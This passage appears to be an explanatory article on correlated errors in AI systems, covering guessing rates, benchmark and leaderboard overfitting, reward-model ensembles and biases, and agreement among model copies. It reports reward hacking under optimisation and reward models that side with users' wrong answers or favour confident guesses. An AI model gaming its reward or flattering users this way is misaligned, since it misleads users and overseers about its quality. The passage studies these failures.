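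In late 2026, rates of guessing differed widely between models. Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These developers compete on many of the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, so this competition clearly does not force their models to guess at the same rate.

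The rates have also changed quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. VentureBeat reported an early comparison in which Google's models had rates of 85% and 88% and two Anthropic models had rates of 48% and 58%. Within about a year, Google went from the high end to the lowest rate on the list. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier and later rates are not strictly comparable, but that change could hardly account for Google's fall from 88% to 4%.

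Which of these models looks best still depends on the scoring rule. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score (penalty of 1) | Score with a penalty of 3 |
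|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |

The last column assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the penalty were higher. Claude Fable 5.1 leads by nine points on plain accuracy but trails by eight when a point is deducted for each error. Developers who care about different columns have a reason to build different models, and the differences in how often models guess may reflect that.

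Benchmarks could still affect guessing despite the spread. There is no comparison group of models whose developers ignored right-or-wrong benchmarks, and every developer's rate might be lower without such benchmarks. Even a rate of 59% could result from strong pressure to guess combined with strong efforts against it. The rate also depends on which questions a model fails to answer correctly. A more accurate model fails mainly on harder questions, where it may be more or less inclined to abstain. A model could also abstain on this test and guess on GPQA if the instructions make clear what each one rewards.

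AA-Omniscience has also become a target. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the firm's overall model index to accuracy on the test and 5% to a low hallucination rate. An earlier version assigned 6.25% to each. The change makes guessing more attractive. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, one more guess would raise its expected index score under the earlier weights only if the guess had more than a 71% chance of being right. Under the current weights, the chance only has to exceed 56%.

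Kalai and colleagues doubted that separate hallucination tests could do much while the main benchmarks rewarded guessing. The large falls at Google and OpenAI are some evidence against this, since they happened while most major benchmarks kept their old scoring. Outsiders can't tell from the scores whether the developers were responding to this test, customer complaints or something else.

When models guess instead of abstaining, they are more likely to give false answers to the same questions, an effect that ordinary leaderboards hide. Suppose two models lack the answers to the same 20% of questions. If one answers wrongly on 59% of these and the other on 50%, independently, and both otherwise abstain, then both give a false answer on 5.9% of all questions. With rates of 11% and 4%, this falls to 0.09%. A benchmark that marks every response as right or wrong would record 20% joint failures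 in both cases, although a user who checks one model against the other is much worse off in the first.

### When many developers reuse one test set

Optimizing for a benchmark can also produce illusory gains. If developers test thousands of versions on the same questions and keep the best, they will choose some versions because those versions happen to suit those particular questions. This is overfitting, and if a whole field did it, all its systems would look better than they are.

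The classic check used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in which a program must name the object shown. Researchers had competed on its fixed test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They drew photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They did much the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and ran a decade's worth of published models on both new test sets.

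| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the new test | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Top model on the original test | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| Same model on the new test | 95.5% | 72.2% |
| Drop in accuracy across models | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Points gained on the new test per point gained on the original | 1.69 | 1.11 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by far more than the one point or so that sampling error could explain. Recht and colleagues reasoned that if the entire field had overfit, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had had longer to tune against the old images. The later, more accurate models lost less, and the ranking barely changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new test, and the lowest two kept their places.

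Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. The difficulty of the task therefore explained the shared drop better than shared measurement did.

The new test could detect overfitting to particular images but not to ImageNet's way of choosing and labelling them, because it deliberately copied that process. Any bias in the process would favour the same models on both tests. For example, if the labelling instructions led workers to prefer one name for an ambiguous object, a model that had learned the preference would score higher on both. Benchmark questions and answers can also end up in the web text that language models learn from, a risk these classifiers mostly did not face.

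*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why so much reuse of test sets did so little damage. It compared 66 ImageNet models in 2,145 pairs. On average, both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. For two equally accurate models, those figures correspond to an error correlation of about 0.6, higher than the 0.47 that Liu measured between families of language models. Nobody had trained these classifiers against a model of human preferences, so a correlation of that size can evidently arise without one, though the classifiers did learn from the same labelled photographs.

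Mania and colleagues proved that this similarity between models limits overfitting. Testing many models on one test set is risky because each model is another chance for a score to exceed its true value by luck. When two models succeed and fail on nearly the same images, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy will also overstate the other's, so the second model adds little new risk. The usual calculation, a union bound, adds up the risk for every model as if these lucky events never overlapped, but Mania and colleagues accounted for the overlap.

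By the usual calculation, researchers can test 257,397 models of average accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that researchers choose all the models before seeing any results, which they seldom do. Mania and colleagues also proved a bound for researchers who choose each model based on earlier scores, but how much it helps depends on how similar the candidate models are.

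As a rough example, suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 75.6%. On a test of 50,000 images, luck moves each score by about 0.19 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best score would overstate the true accuracy by about 0.62 points on average. If the errors correlated at 0.6, the overstatement would fall to about 0.39 points, because the models would share much of their luck, and shared luck does not help one model outscore the rest. Correlated errors therefore make a ranking of models more reliable, although they make a vote among models less useful.

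### When similar entries fall together

Luck that all the models share can still make a whole field look better or worse than it is, because it moves every score at once without changing the ranking. Machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle offer a way to observe this. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard during a contest, but a private leaderboard based on hidden data decides the result. If entrants have fitted the public data too closely, their scores fall when the private results appear.

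Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared these falls across 129 contests. Burtch measured how similar the entries were using code that some teams had published, and measured the fall only among teams that had published none, so that no entry counted towards both measures. Scores fell further on average in contests with more uniform code, and this effect came from the largest falls. The estimated effect was 0.09 for the mean, 0.21 at the 80th percentile of falls and 0.30 at the 95th, with no significant relationship at the median. Severe collective falls were about twice as common in the most uniform contests.

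This finding is compatible with the ImageNet work because the two measure different things. Mania and colleagues asked how far any one model's score might stray from its true accuracy, and Burtch asked how far all the entries fell together. The formula for the variance of an average suggests why uniformity can help with the first and hurt with the second. Suppose 100 teams' luck on the public data is equally variable. If the luck of any two teams correlates at 0.8, the standard deviation of the teams' average luck across contests is about twice what it would be at 0.2. The typical contest would look the same, but extreme results would be more common, much as Burtch found.

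Shared luck probably does not explain the whole result. Luck alone should produce large collective rises as well as large falls and leave the average fall unchanged, but the average fall was also bigger in uniform contests. Contestants may have converged on methods that suited the public data specifically. Some tasks may also cause both uniformity and larger falls. For example, a contest with little public data might lead entrants to the same few methods and also make public scores a poor guide to private ones. Burtch adjusted for the number of teams, the prize, the year and the contest's description, but these may not capture such features, and he presents the result as an association.

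These data also do not show that AI tools made contests more fragile. In a larger sample of 61,565 entries to 285 contests, Burtch found that code became more alike on the surface after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2026, about 92% of the entries that fixed a random seed (an arbitrary starting number that makes results repeatable) used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Variable names and data-loading routines also converged, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not, and the similarity of the overall approaches did not change significantly. Changes over time accounted for only 3% to 7% of the variation in uniformity between contests, and differences between the contests themselves accounted for the rest. The link between uniformity and collective falls is therefore mostly evidence about tasks and contestants, and provides little evidence about the spread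 of AI.

The same comparison of public and private data is possible for language models. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others private. In October 2026, across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. If developers had trained some or all of the models on the published questions, those models should have scored higher on the public set. This is good evidence against memorisation, but only on this one test. Models may still have adapted to the question style and scoring rule, which both sets share.

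### Leaderboards based on votes

Some of the most influential leaderboards have no answer key. On LMArena, a site that VentureBeat calls widely cited, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Every developer who wants a high rank has to please the same voters, so the voters act as a shared grader.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the site, then called Chatbot Arena, had favoured a few large companies. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

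LMArena's operators disputed these findings, replying that any company may submit models for testing and that it is not unfair to the others if one chooses to submit more. This addresses the complaint about access better than the statistical one. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each test score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this error if the ranking stopped relying on the old ones.

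Selection has a more lasting effect when the versions really differ in their appeal to voters. If voters slightly overrate confident or heavily formatted replies, keeping the most popular of 27 versions works like best-of-*n* selection with a shared grader, applied to whole models instead of single replies. New voters will confirm the choice because they have the same taste.

Training on the votes can have a larger effect. Singh and colleagues found that adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate by up to 112% in relative terms on a test made from the site's prompts. They took this as a sign that companies could overfit to the leaderboard without improving as much in general quality. A language model judged that test, so the gain could be different among human voters. A large relative gain can also be a small absolute one when the starting win rate is low.

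These results make it plausible that a popular leaderboard leads different companies to train their models towards the same style. Singh and colleagues studied scores and access to data, but did not measure whether the companies' models grew more alike or began to fail on the same prompts. Companies that never looked at the leaderboard might still have arrived at a similar style, if their own customers and paid raters have the same tastes as the site's visitors.

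## Experiments on reward models: which errors they have in common

A language model usually learns raters' tastes through a reward model. Reward models are cheap enough that researchers can train dozens of them, changing one ingredient at a time. The main ingredients are the preference data, the base model (the language model that a developer turns into a reward model) and the training recipe. If two reward models share an error, these experiments can help show which ingredient it came from.

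### Why equally accurate reward models disagree

The formula given earlier, in which the gap between two scores sets the probability that a rater prefers one reply, is the Bradley–Terry model. Training looks for the scores *r* that maximise the average of this quantity over all pairs in the preference data:

log σ( *r*(*x*, *y⁺*) − *r*(*x*, *y⁻*) )

A pair with a gap of 2 contributes log 0.88, or about −0.13, if the gap is in the right direction, and log 0.12, or about −2.1, if it is in the wrong direction, so confident mistakes lower the total the most.

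The training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If one reward model scores the replies 1 and 3 and another scores them 11 and 13, both fit the data equally well. A model can therefore add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the fit. This causes a problem when reward models are combined, because an ensemble that takes the lowest score from these two would always use the first model's scores and ignore the second's. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

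*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a frozen base model and preference data. Their scores for the same reply still had an average variance above 4. If the models were trained with the plain Bradley–Terry objective, some of that variance may come from arbitrary constants in their scores, which don't affect which reply a model ranks higher.

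A second kind of freedom does affect which reply scores higher. Suppose that in the preference data the longer summary nearly always contains more of the important facts. One reward model may learn to reward length and another to reward important facts, and both will agree with the raters on test pairs from the same data. They will disagree about a long summary with few important facts. The data contain hardly any such summaries, but a language model may start to produce them during training, because training pushes it towards whatever its reward model scores highly. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification.

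### Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of this disagreement comes from each stage of training. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

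The experiments covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The first two used human preferences. For the third, the reward came from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

On test data, the 25 reward models looked interchangeable. At the largest size, their average accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same one only 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 40% if they came from different runs. (Random choice would give 6%.)

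When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above the average summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and those from different pretraining runs scored it 1.68 points above. About 11% of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one fine-tuning run, and another 13% to one pretraining run. The remaining 76% could be real improvement or an error that all 25 reward models have in common, and their scores alone cannot show which.

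An ensemble can remove errors specific to one run. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed in either their fine-tuning or their pretraining seed. The table gives win rates for the largest size, using the average of the five scores. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected output higher than an ordinary output of the same language model.

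| Scorer | Reddit summaries (best of 64) | Assistant replies (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, fine-tuning seeds differ | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, pretraining seeds differ | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more, even though all the runs sampled the same collection of web text. On the Reddit task, it cut the share of prompts lost from 14.7% to 10%.

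The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the models it was used to evaluate, so it might have the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles, although on assistant replies the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly. The PaLM 2 evaluation also showed more reward hacking in the models trained by reinforcement learning. Their win rates fell as training took them further from the starting model, and the evaluation with the larger reward model had shown only part of that fall.

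### Why ensembles still fail

An earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reported more encouraging results. It found no overoptimisation under best-of-*n* selection when the ensemble combined its members' scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. With reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation also required a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. But the study used a "gold" reward model both to label preferences and to judge quality. If that model overrated long replies, the study would have counted long replies as better. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found patterns in the replies that their ensembles failed to prevent.

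After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, compared with only about 8% of replies in the preference data. This rise occurred with the reward model ensemble and with three of its five members, so in this case averaging gave the same result as the majority of members. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so their frequency in the data does not explain their high scores. They may have appeared alongside something else that raters liked.

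Training doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts, as well as the length of the longest passage they copied from the post. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more, so training had greatly exaggerated both tendencies.

Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and it hardly mattered which seed varied. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led to the same simple strategy of saying less. The goal seems to be at fault as much as the reward models, since even a perfect judge of factual accuracy would find fewer mistakes in a short, vague summary, and adding more judges of the same quality would not change that.

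Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the other habits to extrapolation. An ensemble's members tend to disagree about cases close to the boundary between good and bad, so their disagreement is a useful warning there, but far from the training data they can all be confidently wrong in the same direction.

For example, suppose five reward models learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words that each extra word adds between 0.04 and 0.06 points. They then predict that an 80-word summary will score between 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than a 40-word one. The models disagree more than they did on the shorter summaries, but all five still predict a large improvement. If their slopes are evenly spaced, subtracting a penalty of about 0.3 points for their disagreement still leaves a predicted gain of about 1.7 points. If readers stop benefiting from extra words at 40, all five predictions are too high.

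Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that no calculation based only on an ensemble's scores can distinguish an error shared by all its members from a real difference in quality. Suppose every member of the ensemble scores one reply 2 points above another. The first reply may really be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and every member may overrate the first by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality.

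In audits of real reward models, an ensemble of four was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because the models were judged against another reward model, whose mistakes would look like errors they shared. Mistakes in the human résumé ratings would have the same effect. A second test used school mathematics problems with known answers. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and the answer with the highest average score was correct on 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct on about 37%. The five together were right 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model was on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly chose better answers than a plain average. The small language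 model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test is weak evidence about stronger systems.

### What the base model contributes

Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the seed of one base model. Developers choose between base models from different companies, which could make their reward models differ much more. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by reward. The 54 prompts varied the wording, and half asked for the worst thing instead.

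They compared two groups of words that psychologists use to describe human values. "Agency" words, such as freedom, success and ability, concern individual goals. "Communion" words, such as love, family and friendship, concern relationships. When the words were answers to the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative questions. The effects were moderate, at about 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, with a good deal of overlap. The contrast was sharper among the ten highest-scoring words, which for Gemma-based models included on average five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

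These public reward models also differ in their developers and preference data, so the comparison alone does not establish that the base model is responsible. One pair provides stronger evidence because the same developer trained both models on the same preferences. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favoured variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. They checked the word rankings after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

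The difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models shrank with more training data. With subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second, non-overlapping collection, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome most of the difference. The choice of collection mattered little. However, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more strongly towards communion than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama one at the largest amount of data.

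A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings. The amount of data is therefore not the only factor, but comparing these two models does not show how much the extra term contributed.

Meta and Google had already put the base models through preference training, so the leanings could have come from the companies' reward models instead of from the web text used in pretraining. Christian and colleagues checked the released versions that had not had preference training and found the same difference in the probabilities those versions assigned to the words. This suggests that the leanings came from pretraining, though it doesn't identify which text was responsible.

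Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to such a question, so these are shared leanings rather than errors in the ordinary sense. The evidence is also limited to one-word answers and, in the controlled runs, to small models. But ordinary preference data seldom cover the question directly, and the reward model's leaning appears to come from the base model instead. If the same is true of other qualities that the data rarely cover, two companies with entirely separate preference data could share blind spots because they started from the same base model.

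### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for specific faults. Three came from Skywork's second series, which applies one training recipe to different base models. One came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the last was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

The test for length bias used three generated answers to each school mathematics problem: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded. Other tests put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer, or had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward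 model otherwise judged correctly.

| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, normal length | Prefers correct answer, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23 points | 24% |
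| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27 points | 31% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 23 points | 58% |

The older model has the familiar bias towards long answers. All four newer ones have the opposite bias, and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Some of the penalty for length may be deserved, since a small language model wrote the padding in the long answers and could have made the explanations worse. Even so, when developers all correct for the same known bias, their models can all acquire the opposite one.

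All five reward models penalised hedging. Even when both answers were wrong, they usually gave the higher score to the one stated without doubt. The exception was the Ai2 model on one set of factual questions, where it favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. Kalai and colleagues blamed benchmarks for rewarding confident guesses, but these reward models reward them too. If language models guess too readily, changing how benchmarks score abstentions may therefore solve only part of the problem.

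All five models also sided with the user's wrong answer, at rates from 24% to 63%, and all were sensitive to the order of answer options. The older model favoured the last option, and the newer ones generally favoured the first.

Fein and colleagues also looked for a bias towards the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each reply was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to replies that were unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The measure can't rule out that these replies were simply better. The correlation appeared in reward models built on Llama and DeBERTa as well as Qwen, so the base model alone does not explain it. However, in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models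 rank replies from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues looked for it in the reward model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes just before it produces a score. They averaged the activations for padded answers, subtracted the average for normal ones, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that represents padding. They then removed that direction from the activations *h* of every new reply before scoring it:

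*h*(corrected) = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

The correction raised the Ai2 model's accuracy on padded correct answers from 56% to 76% and hardly changed its accuracy on normal ones. The same method nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging in all five models and reduced some of the position biases. Combining these corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Siding with the user proved harder to remove. Reward models seem to represent helpful and unhelpful agreement similarly, so a correction that removes one tends to remove the other. On mathematics questions that the Ai2 model had misjudged, a correct hint from the user led it to the right judgement 96% of the time before the correction and 28% afterwards. After the correction, the model also sided with wrong suggestions more often.

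Even a successful correction may change little in practice. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the older model, and none of the other four changed by more than 0.2 points. A correction can also replace one error with another. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that a length penalty shortened a language model's answers as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

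### Which ingredient produces which error

Two of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested share a Llama 8B base but have different recipes and preference data. Two others of similar size share Skywork's recipe but have different bases. Comparing the pairs gives a rough idea of where each bias comes from.

| Measure | Same base, different recipe and data (Skywork and Ai2, both Llama) | Same recipe, different base (Skywork Llama and Skywork Qwen 8B) |
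|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is padded | 7.5 and 25.0 points | 7.5 and 13.9 points |
| Sides with the user's wrong answer | 31% and 58% | 31% and 24% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 27 and 23 points | 27 and 23 points |
| Correlation of preferred confidence label with correctness | 0.35 and 0.27 | 0.35 and 0.18 |

Changing the recipe and data affected padding and siding with the user much more than changing the base did. The base made the larger difference in the last row, which shows how well a reward model matches labels such as "confidence: high" to answers it judges correctly. The penalty for hedging was similar whatever changed. Each comparison uses a single pair of models, so other differences between the models could explain some of these results.

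Malik and colleagues could better separate the effect of the preference data from that of the base model, because they trained 120 reward models themselves. They combined several base models with two collections of preferences, one from Skywork and one from Tulu, Ai2's training project. The table shows the accuracy of the best reward model for some of these combinations on three parts of RewardBench 2, first with Tulu data and then with Skywork data. The reward model must choose the best of four replies, so random choice would score 25%.

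| Base model | Factual accuracy | Staying on topic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | 74% / 63% | 71% / 94% | 62% / 61% |
| Llama 8B | 75% / 63% | 76% / 92% | 64% / 67% |
| Qwen 7B | 69% / 61% | 76% / 83% | 65% / 72% |

Changing the preference data from Tulu's to Skywork's made every one of these reward models worse at spotting factual errors and better at spotting off-topic replies. The preference data affected these two skills more than the base model did. In mathematics, neither dataset was consistently better, and the Qwen base model scored highest with both. Two reward models with equal accuracy may miss different questions, so the table shows shared weaknesses more directly than shared errors.

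Preference data can hide the fact that reward models share a grader. The Tulu collection contains 270,000 pairs of replies, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the better reply in each. Separate reward models trained on this collection all learn GPT-4o's preferences, including its mistakes. Developers may also share a benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench predicted scores on the new version less well for other developers' reward models than for their own. They took this as a possible sign that the other developers had tuned their models to the original.

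The experiments suggest that preference data, and the way developers curate them, mainly determine how a reward model treats length, factual errors and agreement with the user. The base model contributes mathematical skill and leanings on questions that the preference data barely cover. The separate effect of the training recipe is the least certain, because public reward models with different recipes usually have different data too.

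A company that changes only its base model would therefore probably keep many of the biases in its preference data, and one that changes only its data would keep some of the leanings of its base model. Changing both might still leave the penalty for hedging, which appeared in all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The penalty could arise because the people and language models that label the data rate confident answers higher. If so, changing the labels would do more to remove it than training another reward model on the usual ones.

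## Experiments on trained models: does a common reward make them alike?

Biases that reward models share matter most if the language models trained on them end up behaving alike. Copies of one model may repeat the same answer more often, which matters when someone takes a vote over several of its answers. Models from different developers may also become more similar, which affects anyone who uses one company's model to check another's. The strongest evidence that preference optimisation makes models alike concerns copies of the same model.

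### Copies of one model

Begin and colleagues had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trade in a simulated prediction market on answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question had one true answer and one false one. Each copy started with $100 and kept its gains and losses over 50 questions. On its turn, a copy received the current price of each answer, gave its preferred answer and its confidence, and bought shares if its confidence exceeded the price.

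The errors of two copies had an average correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right on 66% to 70% of questions, and a single copy working alone was right on 70.2%. The margins of error are too wide to say that trading made the copies less accurate, but adding copies didn't visibly improve accuracy. Copies of this model that answered on their own still had an error correlation of 0.59, so most of the correlation probably doesn't come from copies following the market prices they all see, though some of it could.

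Begin and colleagues compared versions of models saved after successive stages of training to find out which stage makes copies agree. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, comes before direct preference optimisation. Ai2 has published a version of Tülu 3, its family of models built on Llama, from after each stage. A research group at Princeton has published a similar pair of versions.

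| Model | Correlation after supervised fine-tuning | Correlation after preference optimisation | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4%, 66.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9%, 78.1% |
| Princeton, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3%, 58.8% |

The Princeton model started close to the 50% that guessing would give. Random guesses are unrelated from one run to the next, so its low starting correlation may partly reflect guessing, and Begin and colleagues rely mainly on the Tülu figures. A final stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers raised the smaller Tülu model's correlation from 0.80 to 0.83, a change within the margin of error.

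The comparison is well controlled, because only the preference stage separates each model from its earlier version. But it measures only how consistently one model answers, because copies that answer independently differ only in the random choice of words. Suppose a model's most likely answer is wrong on 30% of questions and right on the rest, and it gives the other answer in one run out of ten. Two copies then have an error correlation of 0.60. If the model gives the other answer in only one run out of twenty, the correlation rises to 0.78 and accuracy rises from 66% to 68%. These changes are close to those in the smaller Tülu model, even though the most likely answer to every question in the example stays the same.

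A lower sampling temperature has a similar effect. Temperature sets how often a model picks words other than the most probable one. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85, a bigger difference than preference optimisation made in either Tülu model. Begin and colleagues call temperature a contributor and preference optimisation the main driver. To support that ranking, they would need to compare the models before and after preference optimisation at settings that make their outputs equally random.

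Another limit is that each trial used only 50 questions, all with two options, so two copies that were both wrong had to give the same answer. TruthfulQA also targets misconceptions that models may have picked up from common text. The experiment switches preference training on and off but doesn't compare models trained on the same preferences with models trained on different ones, so it can't show whether a common reward makes two developers' models alike.

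### Temperature, roles and mixed models

Begin and colleagues tried to make the ten traders less uniform by giving them different temperatures, then different roles, such as sceptic, Bayesian or subject expert.

| Ten copies of one model | Correlation | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
| Temperatures from 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
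| Ten different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |

The accuracies have margins of error of 3.5 to 5.9 points, so the apparent gain from roles may be chance. There is still reason to expect more from roles than from temperature, because a role changes the prompt, which can change the model's favoured answer. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely but doesn't change which word is most likely. A vote among many high-temperature copies therefore tends to reach the same answer as one low-temperature copy. This holds exactly for one-word answers and roughly when the model reasons first. The higher temperature lowers the correlation between copies by adding noise, which the vote then averages out.

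Giving models different roles doesn't always produce diverse opinions. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) had models review books in the voices of different people and also varied the sampling, but neither was enough to restore the range of opinion found among human reviewers.

Low correlation is also not enough on its own to make a group of models accurate. When Begin and colleagues told some traders to work out the truth and bet against it, those traders' errors had a correlation of −0.33 with the errors of the honest traders. A market with two honest and eight such traders was right only 58.8% of the time. Debate, in which the models exchange arguments before answering, was more accurate than the market with one malicious participant in ten (74.0% against 67.6%) and much less accurate with nine (44.0% against 59.6%).

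Mixing model families lowered the correlation most. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, but only if all ten come from different families. With five copies of Llama and five of Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs would be copies of the same model. If the mixed pairs had the average correlation of 0.40, the ten traders would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Begin and colleagues give about 2.3 for this mix, which would require a correlation of only 0.19 between the two models.

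### Models from different developers

The correlation of 0.40 between families understates how similar the models' tendencies are, because each model's random errors lower it. Dividing by 0.68, the correlation between copies, roughly corrects for this and gives 0.58 as an estimate of the correlation between the two models' underlying chances of error on each question.

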